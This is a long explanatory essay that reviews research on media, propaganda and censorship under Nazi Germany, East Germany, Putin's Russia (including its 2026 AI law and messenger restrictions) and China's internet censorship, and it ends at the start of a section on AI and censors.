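To study the years after competitive elections ended, Adena and colleagues looked at other behaviour. They found that radio helped the Nazis enrol party members as they consolidated the dictatorship. Later it incited antisemitic acts and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities.

Nazi broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had historically been strong. Where it had been weak, they backfired, and people exposed to them took part in less persecution than similar people with poor reception. The historical essay *Medien und Propaganda 1933* (2023) uses other evidence to reach a compatible conclusion, that Nazi messages caught on mainly because they built on values people already held.

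This suggests that a government can entrench itself without converting its opponents. Radio led people who were already sympathetic to join the party or inform on a neighbour, and a regime with more members and informers can frighten everyone else. The backfire probably did the Nazis little harm, because listeners repelled by the broadcasts could no longer vote for another party, and speaking up had become dangerous.

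The government also worked to enlarge the audience. It made manufacturers produce a cheap radio, the *Volksempfänger* or "people's receiver", which cost 76 Reichsmarks according to DW. The set had no short-wave band, which made most foreign stations very difficult to hear. By 1940 every German station carried the same national programme.

Nazi control of radio could not prevent military defeat. The Hamburg station stopped broadcasting on 3 May 1945, and its relay transmitter in Flensburg stopped ten days later. The occupying powers then took over broadcasting and built different systems in their zones. In the west, they set up regional public broadcasters separate from the central government so that no future chancellor could inherit a single national network. In the Soviet zone, the communist Socialist Unity Party became the ruling party and took control of radio and later television.

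### Western television in the East

The communists controlled every East German station but could not keep out signals from West Germany. By the 1980s about 85–90% of East Germans regularly watched Western television, which was in their own language and included programmes about East German politics. The main exception was the district around Dresden, in the far south-east, which other East Germans nicknamed the "valley of the clueless". It was too far from the Western transmitters and lay partly in a valley.

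Many scholars assumed that Western television had undermined the East German regime by showing people a richer and freer country. Kern and Hainmueller tested this assumption in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), using a survey that an East German youth research institute had carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. The 3,564 respondents came from eight districts and were 23 years old on average. Because respondents might hide their views, the institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn.

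Viewers and non-viewers gave much the same answers about the regime. But people who disliked it may have been more eager to watch Western television in the first place, which could conceal an effect in the opposite direction. Kern and Hainmueller got around this by comparing Dresden with the other districts:

effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

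Among those who answered the question, about 98% of people outside Dresden watched Western television at least occasionally, against 32% in Dresden, a difference of 66 percentage points. On a four-point scale of attachment to East Germany, people outside Dresden scored about 0.14 points higher. Dividing 0.14 by 0.66 gives an effect of roughly 0.2 points for each person who watched because the signal was there. The raw gap between districts understates the effect of watching because a third of the Dresden respondents also watched, and the division corrects for this.

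Western television made young East Germans more supportive of the communist regime. After adjustment for age, sex, family background and other characteristics, the effect was between 0.19 and 0.26 points on each of three questions, about attachment to the country, belief in Marxism-Leninism and agreement with how the leaders used their power. Kern and Hainmueller describe this as an increase of 11–15%. It is about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. That is large for a television signal, but far too small to turn a committed opponent into a supporter.

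The most likely reason is that people watched for fun. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and access to Western television raised satisfaction with leisure by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Another theory was that reports of Western unemployment and drug abuse put viewers off capitalism. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

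The method depends on Dresden being otherwise similar to the rest of the country. Kern and Hainmueller found nothing unusual about the district in 24 social and economic measures, from housing to the crime rate, or in the results of the fairly free elections of 1946. Few people are likely to have moved away for better reception, since the average East German moved to another county about once in a lifetime. A 1984 survey gave similar results, even when Greifswald, a north-eastern town with poor reception, replaced Dresden in the comparison.

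Applications to emigrate also suggest that people without Western television were more discontented. They are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers because applicants risked their jobs. In 1988 Dresden had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average of the eight districts. Within the Dresden district, counties with no Western television averaged 6.0 a year between 1985 and 1988, and those with full or partial reception averaged 2.8. However, East Berlin had excellent reception and the second-highest rate of the eight districts, at 11.8, so television was not the only influence.

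The East German regime slowly came to tolerate Western television. In 1961 communist youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west. By the 1980s local officials were defending illegal satellite dishes. Those in the town of Weissenberg told their superiors that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But the party leadership seems to have accepted such arguments, because it legalised almost all private dishes in August 1988.

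Fifteen months later the Berlin Wall opened.

### The protests of 1953 and 1989

The same Western television may have calmed people in ordinary years and stirred them up in a crisis. *Sometimes Less Is More* (American Journal of Political Science, 2019) provides some evidence for the second effect. It covers the weeks before the 1989 revolution, when thousands of East Germans were fleeing through neighbouring countries and state television was hiding the scale of the exodus. Viewers turned against the state's news when Western reports showed that it was misleading them. This is compatible with Kern and Hainmueller's result, since their survey ended before the crisis began and asked about the regime in general. It also shows how censorship can fail when a rival source is within reach, since each lie viewers discover gives them a reason to distrust the next broadcast.

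Distrust of the news does not necessarily lead to protest. *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) presents a study by Kern, which concluded that Western television had not helped the protests of 1989 to spread. A later study by Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, *How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, also found no evidence that it had played an important role in mobilising people. Dresden itself saw some of the earliest large demonstrations, though it had a special reason, because trains carrying refugees to the West passed through its main station.

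Research on an earlier uprising, in June 1953, reached a similar conclusion. Strikes and demonstrations broke out across East Germany, and observers on both sides blamed or credited RIAS, an American-run radio station in West Berlin. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff compared protests in each municipality with the strength of the RIAS signal and found no sign that the broadcasts had spread the revolt. Their results suggest that people more likely heard about it from friends, relatives and colleagues.

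### The limits of comparing signals

All these studies estimate the difference a medium makes when one place has somewhat more of it than another and the rest of the country stays as it is. They therefore miss any effect that is equal in both places. If a viewer in Leipzig saw a demonstration on Western television and telephoned a cousin in Dresden, and both joined the next march, the comparison would show no effect of television. Dresden could also receive Western radio. The findings on protest are therefore weaker evidence against an effect of broadcasting than they first appear, and Crabtree and colleagues say that the effects of media on collective action remain uncertain.

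A signal map also cannot show whether a regime would have survived without the medium. If the East German government had managed to block Western television everywhere, it might have had to spend more on consumer goods or on police. Without radio, the Nazi party would still have had newspapers, rallies and stormtroopers.

Broadcasting affected how the East German regime fell. On 9 November 1989 a party spokesman announced new travel rules prematurely at a televised press conference, Western news programmes reported that the border was open, and crowds gathered at the crossings until the guards let them through. Without television the Wall would probably have lasted beyond that night. But the party was changing the rules because it was already losing control of the population, and it could no longer count on help from Moscow. East Germans also had Western broadcasts during the 1953 uprising,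 which Soviet tanks crushed, but Soviet forces did not intervene in 1989.

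## Russia since 2000: from television to messaging apps

Vladimir Putin became acting president of Russia on the last day of 1999 and is still president. His main rival broadcaster, the television channel NTV, was in Moscow, whereas the East German leadership could do nothing about its main rival, which broadcast from another country. The Russian state took control of NTV in April 2001. Putin's government later extended its control to social networks and private messaging, and in 2026 it began to regulate AI models.

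### NTV and the election of 1999

In the late 1990s most Russians got their news from three national television channels. The state owned one and held 51% of another, which reflected the views of the businessman Boris Berezovsky, then a Kremlin ally. The third, NTV, belonged to Vladimir Gusinsky, whose media group favoured the Kremlin's opponents in the parliamentary election of December 1999. NTV was independent of the government but not neutral. It had helped Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996.

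NTV's signal reached about three quarters of the population. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared the 1999 election results in places with and without it, much as the studies of Germany did with radio. After adjusting for measurable differences between places, they judged reception to be close to accidental. NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. The lower turnout suggests that some people whom NTV put off the government did not vote.

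The government's party, Unity, came second with 23% of the national vote. Three quarters of the country could receive NTV. If the channel had the same effect throughout that area, Unity would have gained 8.9 points there without it, or nearly 7 points nationally. That would have put Unity first with about 30%.

Opponents of the government may already have been more likely to watch NTV, so Enikolopov and colleagues also used a survey that recorded people's voting intentions a month before the election. Among people with similar intentions, those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition. But Unity was only about three months old and had few loyal voters, so the same coverage might have done less damage to an established party.

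The state took NTV through a dispute over debt. In June 2000 prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for three days on a fraud charge. A month later he agreed to sell his media group to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, in return for a promise that prosecutors would drop the case. He left the country and disowned the deal. But Gazprom had guaranteed the group's loans, and it used that debt to take over the channel's board. Gazprom's managers moved into NTV's offices on 14 April 2001. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Russia had used Gusinsky's detention to make him sell. Many of NTV's journalists moved to a smaller channel, which went off the air in 2002, and then to another, which closed in 2003. Berezovsky had by then fallen out with Putin and given up his stake in the other channel, so no national television channel remained outside the Kremlin's influence.

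### VKontakte and the protests of 2011

In December 2011 tens of thousands of Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Many of them organised on VKontakte (now VK), the country's dominant social network. Cities where people joined social networks early might have been more prone to protest anyway, so Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, looked for a chance reason why some cities had more VK users than others.

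Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006, just after graduating from university in St Petersburg, and its first users were students there, who invited their friends from home. VK therefore spread earlier in cities that happened to send students to the university in Durov's years than in similar cities whose students went a few years before or after. "Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" used this difference to estimate that 10% more VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. A corrigendum was issued in 2023, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

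Support for the government was higher where more people used VK, so the network did not turn people against the government. The authors conclude that VK helped protesters mainly by making it easier to coordinate. Cities where users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, as one would expect if people needed to be on the same network to organise. Even a network full of government supporters can therefore be dangerous to the government if opponents can organise on it.

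Durov publicly refused a request from the FSB, Russia's security service, to close opposition groups on VK during the protests. Over the next two years, investors friendly to the Kremlin bought most of the company, and it dismissed him in April 2014. He left Russia, saying he had also refused to give the FSB data about the organisers of protests in Ukraine. Companies linked to Gazprom gained control of VK in 2021. Its chief executive is now Vladimir Kiriyenko, whose father is deputy head of Putin's administration.

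### Blocking the foreign platforms

The government could not buy Facebook or YouTube, and it took years to learn how to block them. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) describes a 2017 law on virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through another server, usually abroad. VPNs remained legal, but their operators had to block whatever Russia had banned. In 2018 the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block Telegram, a messaging app that Durov had launched after VK. The attempt knocked out many unrelated websites, but Telegram kept working. A law that took effect in November 2019 required every telecommunications operator to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor could control itself.

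Roskomnadzor blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram within three weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A new law punished "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison, and the last independent broadcasters in Moscow closed or went into exile.

YouTube, which carried many of the exiles' programmes, stayed available until August 2024 and then became very slow. The authorities blamed wear on Google's equipment, but Google denied that a technical fault or its own actions were the cause, according to UA.News' *Russia is experiencing issues with downloading and updating apps on Google Play*. Users may blame a slow service on the company that runs it, whereas a ban clearly comes from the state. By June 2026 only 6% of Russians got news from YouTube channels of any kind, according to a survey by the Levada Center, the country's best-known independent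 pollster (*Основные источники информации и доверие им в июне 2026 года*, 2026).

### Telegram, WhatsApp and Max

Russia blocked voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025 and slowed Telegram further in February 2026, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). In six months of 2026, Moscow courts fined Telegram more than 100 million roubles. In July the FSB announced that Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, faced a charge of assisting terrorism because the platform had not removed channels used to plan attacks, according to Interfax's *Telegram оштрафован еще на 3,8 млн рублей за неудаление запрещенного контента*.

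The government wants people to use Max, a messaging app that VK launched in 2025. Phones sold in Russia must come with Max installed, and The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026) reports that the large mobile operators agreed not to charge for the data it uses. According to UA.News' *У рф заявили про залучення 140 мільйонів користувачів до шпигунського месенджера Max*, Max's privacy policy lets VK pass data directly to the FSB, and researchers who examined the app's code found that it could collect a user's location and record sound and video. The European Union sanctioned Max in July 2026. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores that summer.

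The daily figures in this table come from Sibnet's *Россияне сократили интернет-активность*. The monthly figures for WhatsApp and Telegram come from CNews and cover only Android phones. The figure for Max is VK's own, as reported by UA.News.

| App | Daily users, May 2026 | Change since January | Monthly users, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 25.6 million | −43% | 57.9 million |
| Telegram | 40.2 million | −49% | 114 million |
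| Max | 68.6 million | +37% | over 109 million |

Telegram's monthly audience was a quarter larger in September 2026 than a year earlier, even though its daily audience had halved in the spring. Part of the difference may reflect a recovery over the summer. A monthly count also includes anyone who opened the app once, so many people have probably kept Telegram for occasional use and moved their everyday conversations elsewhere. That could be enough for the government's purposes. The VK study found that protests were rarer where people were divided between two networks, so spreading Russians over three messaging apps may make it harder to organise, even though all three still work. In Levada's June survey, 18–19% of people got news from Telegram channels, about half as many as before the spring restrictions, while 13% used channels on Max.

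The authorities also cut off mobile internet for hours or days at a time, usually citing the danger of Ukrainian drones that navigate by mobile networks. The danger is real, since Ukraine attacked several Russian airfields in June 2025 with drones launched from lorries, but it explains some shutdowns better than others. Buryatia, some 4,500 km from Ukraine, will keep its restrictions until the war ends and has never declared a drone alert, according to UA.News' *W Buriacji dostęp do mobilnego internetu będzie blokowany do końca wojny*. Nobody outside the government can give a reliable total of shutdowns, because the available counts differ so widely. The UA.News report cites a monitoring group that records mobile cuts in 60–70 regions every day, while the VPN provider Amnezia counted only 80 incidents in 36 regions in the five weeks to 20 October, according to Pedler (2026), *Map shows scale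 of Russia's growing internet crackdown*.

### Rules for AI assistants

Putin said in November 2025 that generative AI models could end up "shaping the semantic space of entire countries", according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. In March 2026 the government proposed restricting foreign AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, citing "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security* (2026) links the proposal to a military doctrine that treats people's values as a battlefield, which it traces to the Kremlin's reaction to the protests of 2011 and 2012.

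By June, the government had backed away from a general ban on foreign models (Кодачигов, 2026, *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей*). Organisations in sensitive sectors that already use foreign models may keep them until 2032, provided the data stays in Russia. The final law, which took effect on 1 September, mostly offers Russian developers benefits if they meet certain conditions. A model can qualify for state support and perhaps a protected market if its developer is a Russian company, it runs in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and it passes a check against Russian law and "traditional values" (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026, *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*). The rules for the check were still in draft in October. Under the draft, laboratories would question each model and try to get past its safeguards, and the digital ministry would make the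 final decision.

The law calls a model "sovereign" if all its components are Russian and "national" if it builds on a foreign open model. A further draft rule would make hospitals, schools and government offices buy a sovereign model if it cost at most 1.5 times as much as a national one, according to Vedomosti's *Планка вместо списка* (2026). As of late 2026, Russia has no general ban on foreign assistants, but the government can require Russian ones in sensitive work. According to ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, Putin warned on 26 November that models trained on foreign values pass those values on to millions of people, and proposed that phones offer a choice of assistants, including Russian ones. A deputy prime minister says that over half of Russia's AI users already use domestic models.

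Many of those models are only partly Russian. Yandex, the country's main search company, built its YandexGPT 5 Pro on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and other Russian developers have done the same. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that export controls keep the best Western chips out of Russia, except for smuggled ones. A Russian company can retrain a Chinese model on politics, but others selected the text and judgements used to train the original model.

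### Getting round the blocks

Russians have responded to the blocks by installing VPNs. Glavcom's *Два телефони і VPN*, which summarises a Reuters investigation from June 2026, cites Levada data showing that the share of people who admit to using one rose from 23% in 2022 to 36% in 2026. A commercial survey by MAR Consult found that 52% used one, according to CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026). Of those users, 61% wanted to reach blocked sites and services, or about a third of everyone surveyed. Only 10% planned to give up their VPN.

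Russians can use a VPN to reach exiled journalists, but many use one to message relatives on WhatsApp. There is no reliable count of the exiles' audience inside Russia. The 6% who get news from YouTube give a rough idea of the audience on one of the exiles' main channels, but that figure includes viewers of other programmes and misses people who read exiled outlets on Telegram or prefer not to tell a pollster. By contrast, 24% of Russians in Levada's June survey got news from television and used no online source.

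Evasion is also getting harder. Since April 2026 banks, state agencies and large online shops have turned away visitors who are using a VPN, so people switch their VPNs on and off all day. The government has budgeted nearly 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering over the next three years. Roskomnadzor spent 2.27 billion on software that recognises VPN connections from the size and timing of data packets, without reading their contents, according to TechRadar's *Russia turns to AI filters to hunt down VPNs in 2.2-billion-ruble crackdown*. The software has 101 users and seems for now to help officials decide what to block. Telecommunications sources say that such traffic analysis misclassifies 5–6% of cases, a serious nuisance for companies whose own networks look like VPNs. By late November the proxy servers that many people use to reach Telegram were lasting only minutes before Roskomnadzor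 blocked them (Antipov, 2026, *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты. РКН вышел на новый уровень блокировок*).

### What people tell pollsters

Respondents to all these surveys could get into trouble for some of their answers. One way to measure how much they hide is a list experiment. Researchers show half the respondents the names of three politicians and ask only how many they support. The other half see the same three names plus Putin's. If the first group averages 1.2 and the second 2.0, about 80% of people support Putin, and no individual has had to reveal a view of him. The political scientist Timothy Frye and three colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated Putin's support at about 80%, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly.

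That was before the wartime laws, so people may well hide more now. Many also refuse to take part, which a list experiment cannot correct for. Changes between polls are probably more reliable than the levels, as long as fear has not changed much in between. VTsIOM, a state pollster with no obvious reason to exaggerate bad news, recorded a fall in Putin's approval from 75.1% in February 2026 to 65.6% in April, during the worst of the new internet restrictions. Glavcom also lists rising prices, higher taxes and weariness with the war as possible causes. The Levada Center's *Проблемы с мобильным интернетом, блокировка мессенджеров, нехватка бензина* (2026) reports that in August about a fifth of Russians said internet restrictions had seriously disrupted their lives, while a third said the same of petrol shortages.

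### What keeps Putin in power

Imprisonment and exclusion from the ballot have kept Putin's opponents from power more directly than television has. Alexei Navalny, the most prominent of them, could not run for president in 2018 because of a fraud conviction that the European Court of Human Rights had found arbitrary. He survived a poisoning in 2020, returned to Russia in 2021 and went to prison, where he died in February 2024. That month the election commission refused to register Boris Nadezhdin, an anti-war candidate, saying that too many of his supporters' signatures were invalid. Even voters who read the exiled press could not vote for either man, and Putin then won with an official 87%.

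War has also raised Putin's approval. In Levada's polls it rose from 65% in January 2014 to 80% in March, when Russia annexed Crimea, and it jumped again after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It is hard to separate the effect of patriotism from that of television coverage, because most Russians followed both events on state channels.

There is still a good case that Putin could not have lasted without controlling the media. A single independent channel reduced his side's vote by almost nine points in 1999, and United Russia, the successor to Unity, officially won only 49% in 2011, even with fraud. A hostile NTV might have turned that setback into a defeat. Control of the news also makes the other methods easier to use, since jailing an opponent provokes less anger if most viewers have only ever heard that he is a thief. The Kremlin's latest restrictions have also done serious harm to its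 own interests. Mobile internet in Moscow failed for three weeks in March 2026, which, according to Glavcom, infuriated officials who needed Telegram to organise the vote for United Russia. Leaders who accept such harm evidently believe that information matters, though they may be wrong about how much.

However, Putin won the presidential election of March 2000 in the first round, with 53% of the vote, while NTV was still independent. The economy then grew by about 7% a year until 2008, which would have made almost any president popular. Guriev and Treisman classed Putin's Russia as an informational autocracy, but since 2022 it has relied much more on fear. If persuasion had been enough, the government would have had less need for long prison sentences. The government has also survived even though perhaps a third or more of the population uses VPNs.

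Media control probably mattered most in Putin's first decade or so, when elections still carried some risk and a few points could have decided whether he won a majority. Today the courts and the election commission would probably keep him in office for some time even with an open internet, though protests would be easier to organise and the war harder to justify to the public. The Kremlin does not seem entirely sure that he is this secure. Before the parliamentary election of September 2026 it postponed a planned charge on heavy use of foreign internet traffic, and Putin called it "counterproductive" to focus only on bans. Hungary's government also captured much of the media, but it let its main challenger run and lost power in 2026.

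## China: internet censorship and the demand for uncensored news

Russia blocked foreign platforms after millions of people had come to rely on them, and many now use VPNs to reach them. China blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009, before most of its people had tried them, and Chinese companies supplied replacements. Estimates from the 2010s put the share of Chinese internet users who got around the censorship at between 1% and 8%, although the software cost little or nothing. The best experiment on the subject suggests that these gaps in the censorship do the government little harm, because few people use them to look for political news.

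### How the system works

The Great Firewall, which has operated since 2003 under the Ministry of Public Security, filters traffic between China and the rest of the internet. When a phone in Beijing tries to open a banned site, the filters can return a false address for it or discard the traffic. They can also read the site's name in the first message of an encrypted connection and forge a signal that makes both ends close the connection. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that the firewall blocked nine of the world's twenty most visited news sites.

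VPNs get around these filters. At the time of Chen and Yang's study, the government could have disrupted them far more than it did. It cut off some of the cheaper ones during the annual session of parliament but left most VPNs alone for the rest of the year, presumably because many businesses needed them.

The Firewall does not stop posts on Chinese sites, so the state makes the companies that run those sites responsible for what users write. A company that breaks the censorship guidelines can be fined or shut down. Individual sites therefore employed up to 1,000 censors, according to *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). Keyword filters catch some posts before publication, but users learned to evade them with wordplay. For example, they mocked the official goal of a "harmonious society" by writing "river crab",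 which sounds like the Chinese for "harmonious". Human censors are harder to fool. The government also floods social networks with its own posts.

### What the censors removed

King and colleagues found that Chinese censors usually left up posts criticizing officials but deleted posts about crowds, such as one outside a city hall, even when the posts took the officials' side. If the bridge scandal had happened in a Chinese city, posts calling the officials thieves would probably have survived, which most observers would not have expected.

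They downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites in the first half of 2011, mostly before the censors had reached them, and kept returning to see which had vanished. In a sample of about 127,000 posts on 85 topics, they found 87 sudden surges of discussion and traced each to an event. They then calculated

censorship magnitude = % removed during the surge − % removed at other times

The average was 27 percentage points for events that were protests or seemed likely to lead to one, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. The censors removed about 80% of posts on three protest-related events, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, whether the posts criticised the state or supported it. They removed about 10% of both critical and supportive posts on the one-child policy, corruption and food prices.

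The rule covered events with no political content. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation led to a rush on shops in Zhejiang province, and the censors deleted posts about it. But they left up a tirade that called the government of Yulin "shameless" and claimed that all its officials kept mistresses. The main exceptions to the rule were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed all the time.

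This study could not cover posts that automatic filters had stopped before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted their own posts, randomly assigning the kind of post. The experiment confirmed that censors focused on collective action. Two thirds of the sites used automatic review, but it relied on crude keyword matching, and people had to correct its mistakes. The researchers also built a small social network inside China, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, which implies 50,000 to 75,000 censors across all the companies.

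Other researchers doubt that the censors tolerated criticism so readily. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts King and colleagues' account with Tai's conclusion that the party tends to ban news that "directly threatens the legitimacy of the regime". The political scientists Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that much of the criticism in the 2011 data answered the government's own requests for public comment, so the censors had a special reason to leave it up. Counting deletions also misses what people were too afraid to write. That fear has probably grown, because in 2013 China's highest court allowed prison sentences of up to three years for defamatory posts that reached 5,000 views or 500 shares.

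The 2011 results are therefore better evidence of what the censors considered urgent than of what was safe to say. The censors' priorities make sense if the government worries most about people coordinating, which was also what made VKontakte dangerous to the Kremlin.

### Posts that change the subject

In 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of some 470,000 people in south-east China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts that online commentators had reported to the office as completed work. Nearly all came from government agencies, including the tax bureau and the district court. There was no sign of the fee of 50 cents (about $0.08) a post that many Chinese people assumed the government paid commentators to argue with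 its critics.

The commentators hardly ever argued. The study classed about 80% of their posts as cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans or tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% as uncontroversial praise or suggestions. The posts came in bursts. After deadly riots in the western region of Xinjiang in 2013, the district reported hundreds of new posts within hours, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream".

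To see whether other places did the same, King and colleagues identified likely commentators in 100 randomly chosen counties. Of their posts, 64% were cheerleading and about 8% were argument or taunting of foreign countries. The team then messaged a sample of suspected commentators privately to ask whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% among commentators known from the emails and 19% among other users.

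The study's best-known figure, 448 million fabricated posts a year, is much less certain. It starts with an estimate of 154,000 posts in Zhanggong, or 0.53 for each internet user. Multiplying that rate by China's 618 million users would give about 328 million. King and colleagues get a higher total because they first scale up to the surrounding province, using about 20 million internet users when they multiply and 14.7 million when they later divide. A few hundred million is a safer estimate. They also could not measure how many readers the posts distracted, so the evidence for flooding covers what officials did but not how it affected the public.

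### Free access for Beijing students

Chen and Yang tested the effects of giving people uncensored internet access. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, most from one of the most elite and liberal in the country. They set aside 331 who already used tools to get round the Firewall and randomly divided the rest into four groups. One group got nothing. Another got a fast VPN, worth $25 a month, free for 18 months. A third got the VPN and four months of encouragement to read foreign news. The last got only the encouragement, so the researchers could check whether their messages alone changed people's answers.

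The encouragement began with two months of newsletters telling the students about blocked news sites and how their reporting differed from that of domestic media. Over the next two months, the students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

Free access alone led very few students to foreign news. Only 55% of the students given only the VPN activated it, while 86% of those who won a subscription to a Chinese video service in the same period activated theirs. The regular VPN users spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites. Young East Germans had also used foreign media mainly for entertainment.

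The newsletters made little difference to what students read either, so the main obstacle was not that students didn't know these outlets existed. The quizzes did increase reading. While they ran, students who had activated the VPN spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes a week across everyone offered the VPN, including those who never activated it. For comparison, paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes a week. Reading rose sharply in weeks with more censored news, such as when journalists published the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore companies that implicated relatives of Chinese leaders.

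By April 2017, students who had received both the VPN and the encouragement differed from the others in several ways:

- They answered 0.9 more questions correctly out of seven on recent censored events, and did no better on events that domestic media had covered.
- Their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale, a fall of about a fifth.
- They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9% that year, 0.9 percentage points less than the others did. They also became too optimistic about American growth, so uncensored news did not make all their beliefs more accurate.
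- The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 points higher, against 21% among the others.

They were no more likely to report taking part in protests. Across all measures combined, the typical student in this group moved from the 47th percentile of the sample to the 55th, a clear but limited change. Students who received the encouragement without the VPN answered much like those who received nothing, so the change seems to have come from reading the news.

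About a quarter of the students dropped out before the final survey, at similar rates in every group. Fear probably did little to distort the students' answers. A list experiment, like the one researchers used to measure Putin's support, estimated that 70% did not completely trust the central government, and 69% said so when asked directly.

When the free subscription ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. Chen and Yang think students had lacked interest largely because they mistakenly believed foreign news would add little. Such a belief can last indefinitely. Suppose a student expects uncensored news to be worth $1 a month and a VPN costs $5. The student won't buy one, even if they would value the news at $8 after reading it for a month.

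Students passed on little of what they learned. Having a roommate who had read about a censored event raised a student's chance of correctly answering a question on it by about 12 percentage points. News of the Panama Papers spread more. Among students without the combined treatment, 56% could answer the question about the Panama Papers if no roommate had received the treatment, and 78% could if one had. People cannot ask about an event they have never heard of, and those who know about it may assume that everyone does. Those who know also have to pass the news on by word of mouth, because the messaging apps are censored too.

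Beijing's elite students are a small and unusual group. They are more curious and more comfortable with technology than most Chinese people, so the rest of the population might be less interested in foreign news. But they also have more to gain from the present system, and the treatment had larger effects on students from poorer families.

### When a block sends people over the wall

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Users were accustomed to the app, and many wanted to regain access to their photographs. By the next day, four of the 50 most popular free iPhone apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

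Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, used location-tagged posts, app rankings and visits to Wikipedia to study the block's effects. They found that it led millions of people to acquire VPNs, which many then used to join Twitter and Facebook. These users had shown little interest in politics, but they began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia, follow Chinese activists and discuss the Hong Kong protests. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Unlike ordinary backlash, it does not depend on anger about censorship, because people need only want to keep using a favourite app.

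The students with free VPNs had not become political in this way. One difference is that Instagram's users crossed the Firewall during a protest movement that filled the sites they were joining. Chen and Yang also could not see what students read on Twitter or Facebook, where encryption hides individual pages, so they may have missed some exposure to politics. That exposure cannot have been very influential, because the students who received only the VPN changed their views so little.

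Crises have a similar effect. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people who crossed the Firewall for news of the epidemic also came across unrelated political material. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes circumvention software, the number of people posting on Twitter from China rose by about 40% when Wuhan locked down and later settled about 10% above its old level.

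Evidence from other countries suggests that an open internet would be riskier for a government than a firewall with a few holes. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined Gallup polls of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for everyday web use. Between 2008 and 2017, approval of the government fell as 3G arrived in a region, but only in countries that did not censor the internet. The fall was larger where the government censored traditional media but not the internet. The study also found that the Panama Papers made people with 3G more likely to see their government as corrupt. Countries that censor the internet differ from others in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship, but it is consistent with Chen and Yang's finding that uncensored news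 changes minds once people read it.

### AI and the censor's work

In 2011 deleting posts took a great deal of human labour. Censors had to distinguish posts about the riots in the town of Zengcheng from posts about its lychee harvest, and King and colleagues judged that no software could match the censors' accuracy. King (2014), in *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*, estimated the workforce at about 200,000.

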